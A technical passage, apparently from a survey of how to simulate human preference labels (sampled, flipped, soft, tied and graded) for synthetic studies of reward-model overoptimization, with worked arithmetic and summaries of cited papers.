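$$\Delta = T \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.574}{0.426} \approx 0.3$$

Argmax labels would record A as the winner every time, whether the gap was 0.3 or 30.

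Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for multi-step tasks. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data and so could not be told apart by any amount of it. Noiseless comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also give the sizes of the differences, so the noisy data are strictly more informative. This result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and they point out that many other kinds of error lack this property. It also relies on infinite data, in which every pair appears repeatedly.

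In the language-model setting, a learner that doesn't know T can recover $\Delta/T$ but not $\Delta$, since a gap of 0.3 at T = 1 produces the same label probabilities as a gap of 0.6 at T = 2. If all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt also leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Comparisons across prompts would determine these constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons also produced better proxies, partly because the gaps tend to be wider and the labels therefore more accurate.

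Knox and colleagues give an example in which the order of the outcomes isn't enough to identify the better action. A safe action always earns 0. A risky one earns 11 half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average of 0.5, so it is the better choice. If it earned 9 instead of 11, the average would be -0.5 and the safe action would be better. Noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes produce the same labels in both cases, because the win still ranks first, the safe outcome second and the loss third. A learner therefore couldn't work out which action is better from these labels, however many it had.

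Sampled labels distinguish the two cases, but only barely at T = 1, where the safe outcome would beat an 11-point prize about once in 60,000 draws and a 9-point prize about once in 8,100. At T = 10, the rates are 25% and 29%, which a few thousand draws would be enough to tell apart. More noise can therefore make the size of a gap easier to learn. As measured by Fisher information, one label is most informative about the size of a gap when T is about 0.42 times that gap, where the better response wins about 92% of the time.

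Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the logistic loss to fit sampled labels and a linear program to fit noiseless ones. The linear program looks for any set of reward weights that gets every comparison right, and they note that there may be more than one solution. This method avoids the logistic loss's tendency to make scores grow endlessly on argmax labels, but the sizes of the rewards still depend partly on the limits they place on the weights.

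### One label per pair

Real training sets usually have one label per pair, so the infinite-data result may seem irrelevant to them. A single label gives hardly any information about a probability. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1 at T = 1 would take about 400 labels for that pair alone.

The proxy has to learn the size of a reward gap from similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand pairs in which one answer is slightly clearer than the other, each with a true gap of 0.3. Around 574 of the labels will favour the clearer answer. A proxy that detects what the pairs have in common can learn the 0.3 gap from these labels, even though each pair appears only once.

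Sun and colleagues prove a formal version for a simplified reward model, a small network that reads a fixed numerical summary of each prompt and response. With enough comparisons, its scores approach the true ones up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the summary and that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1. A very low temperature violates the second assumption because the better response nearly always wins. A tiny error in the estimated probability then becomes a large error in the score gap. At T = 1, a probability of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, and a probability of 99.9% implies a gap of 6.9.

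### When the sizes matter

Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, so it doesn't benefit directly from the extra information in sampled labels. When the dataset is limited, the noise in those labels also makes the order harder to learn.

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of reward differences as well as the order of responses. Each update changes parameters that affect the responses to many prompts, so it may raise the reward of one response by 0.3 and lower that of another by 1.4. From the order alone, we would see one gain and one loss and couldn't tell that the combined reward had fallen.

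The temperature also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. The usual training loss has no temperature in it, so a proxy trained on labels sampled at temperature T learns score gaps of $\Delta/T$ instead of $\Delta$. At T = 2, even a perfectly trained proxy has gaps half as large as the gold model's, which makes the penalty effectively twice as strong. An experiment that raised the temperature but kept the penalty coefficient fixed would therefore change both the label noise and the effective strength of the penalty. If the gold score then fell less, the stronger penalty alone might explain it. Dividing the coefficient by T, or multiplying the proxy's scores by T, would remove the change in penalty strength, at least for a proxy that fits its labels well.

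### Soft labels

The researcher can also skip the random draw and train the proxy on the probability itself, called a soft label, with the loss that Gao and colleagues used to recalibrate their finished proxies. The loss on a pair is lowest when the gap between the proxy's two scores equals $\Delta/T$, so training does not push the scores to grow without limit.

Soft labels and sampled labels push the proxy in the same direction on average. Suppose the proxy currently has a gap of 0.2 between A and B, which gives A a 55% chance of winning. The slope of the loss is the proxy's probability minus the label. With a soft label of 0.574, the slope is -0.02, which widens the gap slightly. With a sampled label, the slope is -0.45 if A wins and +0.55 if B wins, which is also -0.02 on average over samples. An argmax label always gives -0.45. Training on a soft label is therefore like averaging the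 votes of an unlimited number of simulated raters, each of whom provides one sampled label.

A soft label also removes the need to pool similar pairs. If the proxy's target for A over B is 0.574 and T is 1, the gold score gap must be 0.3, which would otherwise take hundreds of sampled labels to estimate. Soft labels for A–B and B–C determine all three scores up to an additive constant, so the proxy in effect learns the gold model's score gaps directly.

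The temperature still matters because at low values the soft labels approach 0 and 1 and behave like argmax labels. At T = 0.1, the target for B over C is 0.999999, and a proxy gap of 10 gives almost the same loss as the correct gap of 14.

Some methods turn probabilities back into yes-or-no labels. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes a self-training method in which the model rounds its own predicted preferences to hard labels and ignores low-confidence examples. Rounding restores the argmax rule, and the confidence threshold removes the close pairs, where sampling would have flipped the most labels.

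For studying overoptimization, soft labels are the least realistic of the three options. A human rater asked to pick the better response gives a single choice, not a probability. Ten raters per pair would give a rough soft label, in steps of 10%, at ten times the cost. A proxy trained on exact soft labels gets far more information from each pair than a reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons, so it would probably match its gold model more closely and have fewer errors for optimization to exploit.

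## Random flips and other simulated rater errors

Human raters sometimes get easy comparisons wrong, and Bradley–Terry sampling rarely produces that kind of mistake. The simplest way to add such mistakes is to make the argmax label first and then reverse it with a fixed probability $e$:

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = \begin{cases} 1-e & \text{if } r^*(x,A) > r^*(x,B) \\ e & \text{if } r^*(x,A) < r^*(x,B) \end{cases}$$

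Uniform random flips reverse each label with probability $e$, regardless of the gap between the two gold scores. The flip rate doesn't depend on the overall spread of the gold scores either, so there is no temperature to work out. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some of their experiments, and Dubois and colleagues built random flips into their simulated raters.

### Where the wrong labels fall

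On normally distributed gold scores with a variance of one, Bradley–Terry sampling at T = 0.85 also gets 25% of labels wrong, but on different pairs. The damage can be compared by multiplying each pair's chance of a wrong label by its score gap, then averaging over all pairs. This average is the gold reward misjudged, the amount by which the labels favour worse responses.

| Pair | Score gap | Wrong labels, uniform flips | Wrong labels, sampled | Reward misjudged, uniform flips | Reward misjudged, sampled |
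|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.3 | 25% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| B–C | 1.4 | 25% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| A–C | 1.7 | 25% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Average over all pairs | 1.13 | 25% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

At the same flip rate, the wrong labels from uniform flips account for about 1.7 times as much gold reward as those from sampling. The difference is largest on clear-cut pairs. When the gap in gold reward is above 2, a quarter of the labels are wrong with uniform flips, compared with only 5% with sampling.

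Uniform flips also hide the sizes of the gaps. Ideally, the proxy predicts 75% for the better response in every pair, which at least stops its scores from growing without limit. But no three scores can produce 75% on all three pairs, because the A–C gap is the sum of the other two. The best fit keeps the right order but puts B halfway between A and C, 0.76 from each, when the true gaps are 0.3 and 1.4.

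One experiment suggests that the choice between uniform flips and Bradley–Terry sampling may not matter much in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. They compared these two kinds of noise with a third, which adds normally distributed noise to each gold score, at flip rates from 5% to 50%. Sampling produced 25% wrong labels at T = 1.25 for the summaries and T = 0.75 for the replies. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on the labels with DPO and measured how often the gold model preferred its responses to the starting model's. At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise lowered this win rate by similar amounts. But the win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win, and the experiment had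 no separate proxy reward model to over-optimize, so the kind of noise could still affect the gold curves.

### From disagreement to error rates

To choose a realistic flip rate, a researcher needs to know how often people err, but usually only sees how often they disagree. If two raters err independently, each with probability $e$, they disagree when exactly one of them errs. The disagreement rate $d$ is therefore

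$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 25% implies an error rate of about 15%. An error rate of 25% implies 37.5% disagreement, or 62.5% agreement.

Recent papers have measured human agreement on quite different material. *TaP* (2025) had annotators compare model responses to general prompts, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare long research reports. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected judgments of conversation turns, and *SocialArena* (2026) collected judgments of language models' social intelligence.

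| Source | Date | Raters and choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | June 2025 | 300 prompts; A, B or tie | nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | February 2026 | 5,651 pairs, three experts each; A or B | 71.4% between two experts; all three agree on 57.8% |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | August 2026 | five annotators per turn; more than two choices | all five agree on about 25% |
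| *SocialArena* | October 2026 | three annotators; four choices | all three agree on 39%, two of three on 53% |

The arithmetic above applies only to the research reports, where raters had two choices, because extra choices create more ways to disagree. The experts disagreed 28.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 17%, well below the usual 25%.

Other researchers estimate the share of wrong labels directly, and their figures are mostly higher. Im and Li cite a figure above 25% for HH-RLHF, and Gao, Alon and Metzler cite 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. These estimates depend on what counts as the right answer. If the right answers come from other people who err just as often, a mismatch of 19–37% implies an error rate of only 11–25%.

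In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function that experts had written by hand. Some of those contradictions may come from faults in the reward function.

Software estimates vary even more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags likely labelling errors, on several datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, all of which have human labels. The SHP figure is hard to believe as an error rate. If 48% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would match only 52% of them, yet Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a reward model that matches about 74%.

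The appropriate flip rate depends on the dataset. A rate of 25% is plausible for crowdsourced chatbot comparisons but probably too high for comparisons by careful experts.

### When the agreement arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose raters always label half of the pairs correctly and guess on the other half. They then disagree on 25% of all pairs and are wrong on 25%, not the 15% that the calculation gives. In general, if errors are independent and no pair has an error rate above one half, 25% disagreement is compatible with any average error rate from 14.6% to 25%. Bradley–Terry noise falls in between. A temperature that produces 30% disagreement flips about 22% of labels, whereas uniform flips produce the same disagreement at 18%.

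Distinguishing a few very hard pairs from many slightly hard ones takes at least four raters per pair. With two choices, three raters either all agree or split two to one, so the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the average agreement, however the errors are spread.

Shared errors are a worse problem because no amount of agreement data would reveal them. If a confident tone fools every rater on the same 20% of pairs and they get the rest right, they agree on every pair but are wrong on 20% of them. Raters also sometimes disagree because they have different priorities, not because any of them made an error.

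### How many extra labels flips require

Flips make each label less informative, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the proxy has to learn whether clearer answers tend to win. Count a label as +1 if the clearer answer wins and -1 if it loses, and let $m$ be the average over clean labels. Each flip reverses a sign, so uniform flips shrink the average to $(1-2e)m$. The random error in an average of $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with or without flips. To keep the same ratio of signal to random error, the number of labels must grow by a factor of

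$$\frac{n_{\text{flipped}}}{n_{\text{clean}}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Random flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. By this rule, 90,000 comparisons with 25% flips are equivalent to about 22,500 clean ones. If raters disagree with each other on 25% of pairs, the number needed only doubles, so mistaking that disagreement rate for the error rate would make the estimate twice as high as it should be.

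Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two labels are equally common and errors are uniform and independent, kappa equals the same quantity, $(1-2e)^2$. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.428, which implies that they would need about 2.3 times as many labels as error-free experts.

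The rule assumes that flips are independent, that every label has the same flip probability, below one half, and that the pattern to be learned is weak. When the pattern is strong, flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor. If the clearer answer wins 90% of clean comparisons, flipping 25% of labels multiplies the number needed by about 9, because clean labels that nearly all agree have very little random error.

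Im and Li find the same dependence on $e$ for DPO and related methods, using a different proof. They prove that a model's error on new comparisons stays small if the flip rate is far enough below one half, and that the required gap shrinks as the dataset grows. For their guarantee to hold, the number of samples must therefore grow at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of example form two separate clusters and that training stops after a limited number of steps. It doesn't show that training with fewer samples would fail.

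Cheng and colleagues provide a rough check of the formula. They trained simulated robots on labels with uniform flips, using a method that tries to filter out the wrong labels. In a walking task with 500 labels, the average score fell from 806 to 493 when the flip rate rose from 20% to 30%. By the formula, making up for that rise takes 2.25 times as many labels. Doubling the labels at the 30% rate recovered most of the loss, raising the score to 741. The same thing happened in a four-legged walking task and a button-pressing task, although results varied widely between runs.

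For sampled labels, the number needed to offset the noise depends on the reward gap. At T = 0.85, applying the formula to each gap size separately shows that pairs with a gap of 0.3 need 33 times as many labels as they would without noise, while pairs with a gap of 1.7 need only 1.7 times as many. With uniform flips at 25%, both need 4 times as many. Sampling is therefore worse than uniform flips for learning fine distinctions and better for learning obvious ones, which might be why Gao, Alon and Metzler found so little difference overall.

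### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Robotics researchers had the same problem before language-model researchers did. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons of short clips of their own behaviour. Earlier studies had used a simulated teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, which is the argmax rule. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic and wrote a teacher with adjustable faults. Its basic choice rule is

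$$P(\text{clip 0 preferred}) = \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\left(r_t^0 - r_t^1\right)\right)$$

where $r_t^0$ and $r_t^1$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of the two clips, and $H$ is the number of steps. They tested the faults one at a time:

- The stochastic teacher uses $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, which is Bradley–Terry sampling. Here $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature.
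- The myopic teacher always picks the clip with the higher weighted total, but with $\gamma = 0.9$, so later steps count for more. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The mistaken teacher makes the argmax label and flips it 10% of the time.

Two further teachers skip some comparisons or call near-equal clips a tie.

Unlike the other two kinds of error, the myopic teacher's errors are repeatable. The teacher makes the same mistake every time it labels a given pair, so extra labels don't average the errors out, and the label-cost formula doesn't apply. The proxy instead learns a reward function that gives too little weight to the beginning of each clip. Gao, Alon and Metzler left this teacher out of their study because readers don't usually judge a text by its last part. But people have other consistent biases, such as a taste for long answers, and the proxy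 would learn those too.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Comparing results for those two teachers gives only weak evidence about which kind of noise is worse, because the flip rate at $\beta = 1$ varies with the scale of each task's rewards.

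Cheng and colleagues later measured the damage. With 10% flips, PEBBLE succeeded in 93% of button-pressing trials. With 30% flips it succeeded in 22%, even with twice as many labels. Myopia did much less harm. The success rate was 99.8%, compared with 100% for the perfect teacher. In the walking task, PEBBLE scored 877 with the perfect teacher, 763 with the myopic one, and 431 with 30% flips.

Both groups also tried label smoothing, which trains the proxy to give each labelled winner a 95% probability of being preferred, instead of 100%. It barely helped. Smoothing lowers the proxy's confidence in every label equally, so it doesn't identify the wrong ones.

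These results show that flips can ruin the final behaviour, but they don't show that flips cause overoptimization. The agents' proxies were small neural networks trained on a few hundred to tens of thousands of labels, and a proxy trained on so few labels can be poor from the start.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies all five faults to every comparison. It simulates groups of 12 and 100 users, each of whom wants a robot to move in a particular way, such as at a certain speed. The simulated teacher weights later steps more heavily, discards pairs in which neither clip is good, labels near-equal clips as ties, samples a label for the rest and then flips 10% of those labels. The sampling adds little noise. With $\beta = 12$ and weighted totals that can run from 0 to about 9.3, a gap of 0.25 gives the better clip a 95% chance of being preferred before the final flip.

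When Kim and Choi trained robots in the ordinary way, with one reward model per user, the faulty labels lowered average satisfaction in five of eight settings and raised it in three. This isn't good evidence that the faults are harmless, because they trained every reward model until it matched at least 90% of the perfect teacher's labels on unseen pairs, which had already removed much of the damage bad labels could do. It is also impossible to tell which faults mattered, because all five were present at once.

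### Errors that depend on the pair or the rater

Uniform flips give every pair the same error rate, and Bradley–Terry sampling lets the rate depend only on the score gap. Real raters may also err more often on long answers, unfamiliar topics or confusing prose. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model this in two stages. A rater first forms a Bradley–Terry preference with probability $p$, and then something about the pair reverses the recorded label with probability $\varepsilon$:

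$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Xu and colleagues calculate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and how strongly the model being trained prefers one response to the other. They argue that a fixed error rate is unjustified because long or hard-to-read text puts more strain on annotators. With a constant $\varepsilon$, the method would be Bradley–Terry sampling followed by uniform flips.

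Human raters disagree more on some comparisons than on others, and uniform flips do not reproduce this variation. Among the experts who compared research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, which corresponds to about 75% and 67% agreement. *Artificial Hivemind* collected many labels for each pair of answers to open-ended questions. Raters mostly agreed on some pairs but spread almost evenly over all the options on others. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* found that AI judges also match people less well on the items where people disagree, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in the items.

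Bradley–Terry sampling could reproduce some of it, if the contested pairs are also the ones with small gold gaps. An error rate above one half on some recognizable kind of pair would be more worrying. If tired raters pick the worse of two long answers 60% of the time, more labels would make the proxy more confident in the wrong order, and optimization could then push the policy towards bad long answers. Uniform flips below 50% can't cause this, because the labels still favor the better response most of the time on every kind of pair. A study that uses only uniform flips would therefore miss one way human labels might lead to overoptimization.

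Im and Li are more optimistic and expect their guarantee to hold when each label has its own flip probability, with the average probability replacing $e$. That seems reasonable when error-prone pairs are scattered among similar reliable ones, but not when the errors all fall on one kind of pair.

Xu and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets whenever a formula based on features of the pair gave a high enough value. With 40% of labels flipped on HH Golden, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, ordinary DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 98.9% to 58.6%, while DPO with their correction reached 98.8%. These flips followed a pattern that the model could learn, whereas with independent flips at the same rate, most labels would still favor the better response on every kind of pair.

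But Xu and colleagues invented that pattern, and in their data the flip probability depended almost entirely on average length, with a correlation of 0.95. Their correction also used length, so it had a good chance of offsetting the flips. The experiments don't show that human errors follow this pattern. The argument that pair-dependent noise is closer to human data relies on the uneven agreement rates and on plausible reasoning about annotators, not on a direct comparison of simulated and human errors. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that the difference between B-Pref's faults and real human noise needs more study.

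Error rates can also differ between raters. Suppose half of the raters err on 5% of pairs and the other half on 45%. The average is 25%, and two raters drawn at random agree 62.5% of the time, exactly as if everyone erred at 25%. But a researcher who knows who gave each label can give more weight to the careful raters. With the best weights, the errors raise the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 4. Weighting can't help with simulated labels that are flipped uniformly, so in this respect they are harder to learn from than human labels.

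## Ties and near-ties

Every labelling rule described so far picks a winner, even when the two responses are about equally good. Such pairs are common. If gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of one, the gap is smaller than the 0.3 between A and B in 17% of random pairs, and below 0.1 in 6%. "Tie" can refer to three different situations.

Two responses can have exactly equal gold scores when the policy generates the same text twice, when the gold model outputs whole-number scores, or when the computer rounds the scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, scores between 1 and 2 come in steps of about 0.008, and scores between 8 and 16 in steps of about 0.06.

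A gap can also be too small to mean anything. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from an earlier experiment that trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. A user wants help with a running routine, and both replies are questions, one about what kind of running the user is interested in and the other about what kind of program the user wants. Across the ten models, the gap between their rewards averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The argmax label would depend on which of these models a researcher used as the gold model.

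Finally, people may consider two responses equal when the gold model scores them differently, or prefer one when it scores them the same. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the average gap is 0.0, but one reply lists themes from *Oliver Twist* while the other rambles about homelessness. Many readers would probably prefer the list.

### Coin tosses and 0.5 targets

The simplest way to settle an exact tie is to toss a coin, as Aouad and colleagues do. Code without an explicit rule for ties may settle them by position instead. The perfect teacher in B-Pref prefers the first clip only if its total reward is strictly higher, so the second clip wins every exact tie. This hardly matters when rewards vary continuously, but it could if most clips earned zero and their order wasn't random.

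Pairs of identical responses are harmless under any rule for labeling ties. A proxy that scores each response separately gives both the same score whatever its parameters are, so training on the pair can't change those parameters. Dropping these pairs saves computing time and removes test pairs on which the proxy can only guess.

For different texts with equal scores, the researcher can train the proxy on a soft label of 0.5. With $g$ as the proxy's score for one response minus its score for the other, the loss is

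$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g)=\log\left(2\cosh\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

With a target of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the proxy scores the two responses equally. Its slope with respect to the score gap $g$ is $\sigma(g)-\tfrac12$, so training pulls the scores together. The pull strengthens as the gap widens, and the slope's magnitude approaches 0.5. Labeling the pair by coin toss gives the same slope on average, but when the proxy already scores the responses equally, a coin-toss label pushes the scores apart in a random direction, while a 0.5 target doesn't move them.

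Targets of 0.5 also limit the stretching of scores that argmax labels cause. The earlier proxy has gaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 on A–B, B–C and A–C. If A–B has a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the scores are multiplied by about 4.9, rather than continuing to fall as the multiplier grows. This limit disappears if the proxy learns to score A and B exactly equally.

### B-Pref's equal and skip rules

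Lee and colleagues built two rules for such cases into their simulated teacher, which applies them in this order:

1. If the higher of the two clips' total rewards is below a skip threshold, discard the pair.
2. Otherwise, if the totals differ by less than an equal threshold, give the pair a target of 0.5.
3. Otherwise, choose a winner.

The skip rule removes pairs in which both clips are bad, even if their rewards are far apart. The equal rule gives a pair just inside the threshold a target of 0.5 and a pair just outside it a fully confident label, unless the teacher also has other faults.

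Because the tasks have different reward scales, Lee and colleagues set the thresholds to 10% of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip. For example, if the agent earns 800 points in 1,000 steps, it earns an average of 40 points per 50-step clip, so the thresholds are 4 points. The thresholds rise as the agent improves.

On the four-legged walking task, both rules led to better results than perfect labels on every pair. When Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs to label, picking those that the reward models were unsure about produced more 0.5 targets but also higher returns. A tie on an informative pair may therefore be more useful than a clear preference on an uninformative one.

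### Discarding close pairs

Developers often discard close pairs. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training, as cited in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on translating a model's internal activations into text, pairs the highest-scoring eligible candidate of eight with the lowest-scoring one and keeps the pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.2.

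The effect of a threshold depends on the scale of the scores. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) uses 0.20 for one scoring model and 0.02 for another. With normally distributed scores, a threshold of 0.2 removes 11% of random pairs if the standard deviation within a prompt is 1, but 84% if it is 0.1.

Filtering out near-ties makes sampled labels less noisy. At T = 1 and a score variance of one, discarding the closest half of the pairs lowers the flip rate from 27% to 16%. Argmax labels have no flips, but filtering still means the proxy does not have to learn the finest distinctions.

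In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme form of filtering. They trained a preference model on half of a human dataset of summary comparisons, used it to rank 64 new summaries per post, and paired the best with the worst. Adding these pairs to the human data raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen human comparisons from 70.9% to 72.5%, and the win rate of best-of-64 summaries against the starting policy from 85.2% to 90.4%. Adding ordinary pairs labelled by the same preference model lowered accuracy to 70.2%, which Pace and colleagues attribute to labelling errors.

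That reason for filtering doesn't apply to a synthetic study, where the gold model's order is correct by definition. It may not apply to human labels either. Stiennon and colleagues got worse reward models when they filtered human comparisons by confidence. Pace and colleagues, citing this result, suggest that the smaller dataset was the cause and that human labels on close pairs may still be informative.

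Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that filtering human-labelled data by the score gaps from an initial reward model helped. Policies trained with the resulting reward models performed better according to GPT-4. The reward models' "calibrated accuracy" also rose, but this is the accuracy implied by their own score gaps, so overconfidence would raise it too.

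### Two models with a third outcome

A simulated rater can also answer "tie". Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. With $\theta = e^\alpha$ and a gold gap of $\Delta$, their model gives

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins})=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

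One can simulate this at T = 1 by adding Gumbel noise to each gold score, as in Bradley–Terry sampling, and declaring a tie if the noisy scores are within $\alpha$ of each other.

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(\text{A wins})$$

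Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, at $\theta = 1$ or $\nu = 0$. Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which gives $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. For A and B, with a gap of 0.3, the results are:

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 57% | 43% | – | 57% |
| Rao–Kupper | 31% | 20% | 49% | 61% |
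| Davidson | 29% | 21% | 50% | 57% |

The last column shows the main theoretical difference. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that Davidson's model respects Luce's axiom, a classic assumption about choice from which the Bradley–Terry model follows. Allowing ties therefore doesn't change the odds between A and B. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gate, where the rater first decides whether there is a winner and, if so, picks one with the Bradley–Terry probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold affects both decisions.

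The models differ more on clear pairs. For A and C, with a gap of 1.7, Rao–Kupper gives a 30% chance of a tie and Davidson 42%, which seems high for such a large gap.

When every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks items by total points, with two for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). A Bradley–Terry model with targets of 0.5 for ties gives the same ranking in this case, so a separate tie label may add little if only the order matters.

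### Training on ties

Most preference datasets force a choice. Liu and colleagues work out what happens if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to toss a coin whenever they see a tie. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns the gap

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

At $\theta = 3$, a gap of 0.3 shrinks to 0.23 and a gap of 1.7 to 1.35. The order stays the same, so best-of-n would make the same choices, but the smaller gaps make a KL penalty effectively stronger. For gaps of this size, the forced labels look almost the same as Bradley–Terry labels at a temperature of 1.3, so a researcher can't easily tell from them whether the raters saw ties or were noisy.

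Liu and colleagues also had two language models mark ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553. They then compared ordinary DPO with a tie-aware version on subsets containing different shares of ties. The tie-aware version won more often as the share rose, and won clearly when every pair was a tie. The all-tie subset is an easy test for the tie-aware version, because ordinary DPO then learns only from choices between responses that the language model considered equal.

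Chen and colleagues' translation experiment is closer to a synthetic study with argmax labels. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, in which the higher scorer still counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered translation quality at nearly every KL divergence. Using either tie-aware model instead gave the same quality as training on clear pairs alone, at a smaller KL divergence.

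The model trained only on clear pairs was often almost certain about unseen tied pairs, which BLEURT scored nearly equally. Its reward gaps on these pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding tied pairs with ordinary labels to the training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and labelling them as ties reduced it to 1.3 with Rao–Kupper and 2.0 with Davidson. A proxy trained on filtered data might be similarly overconfident about close pairs.

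### Graded labels

Some datasets record how much better one response is than the other. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two such datasets, each with seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with "approximately equal" in the middle. Their method learns the thresholds on the reward gap that separate the levels. With only three levels and symmetric thresholds, the method is the Rao–Kupper model.

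They compared this with three simpler methods: requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences, giving stronger preferences more weight, and converting each level to a soft label. Across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, their best version beat all three alternatives in 7 of 12 comparisons. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best alternative, but with Zephyr it scored 76.8% against 80.7%.

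The method also made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and the average gap on those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The gap may have shrunk partly because the method penalizes large thresholds, which can reduce the scale of the scores.

Gold scores can easily produce graded labels. With cut-offs at score gaps of 0.25 and 1, A would be labelled slightly better than B and much better than C. Labels based on exact cut-offs would give the proxy more information about the size of each gap than a human's choice between two responses does.

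### Close pairs in synthetic studies

When two gold scores differ by 0.05, a human rater following the Bradley–Terry model at T = 1 would prefer the better response just 51% of the time. It would take about 6,400 labels from similar pairs to detect this preference at two standard errors. With argmax labels, a few dozen pairs with small gaps in the same direction would be enough, so the proxy can easily learn even the gold model's smallest quirks.

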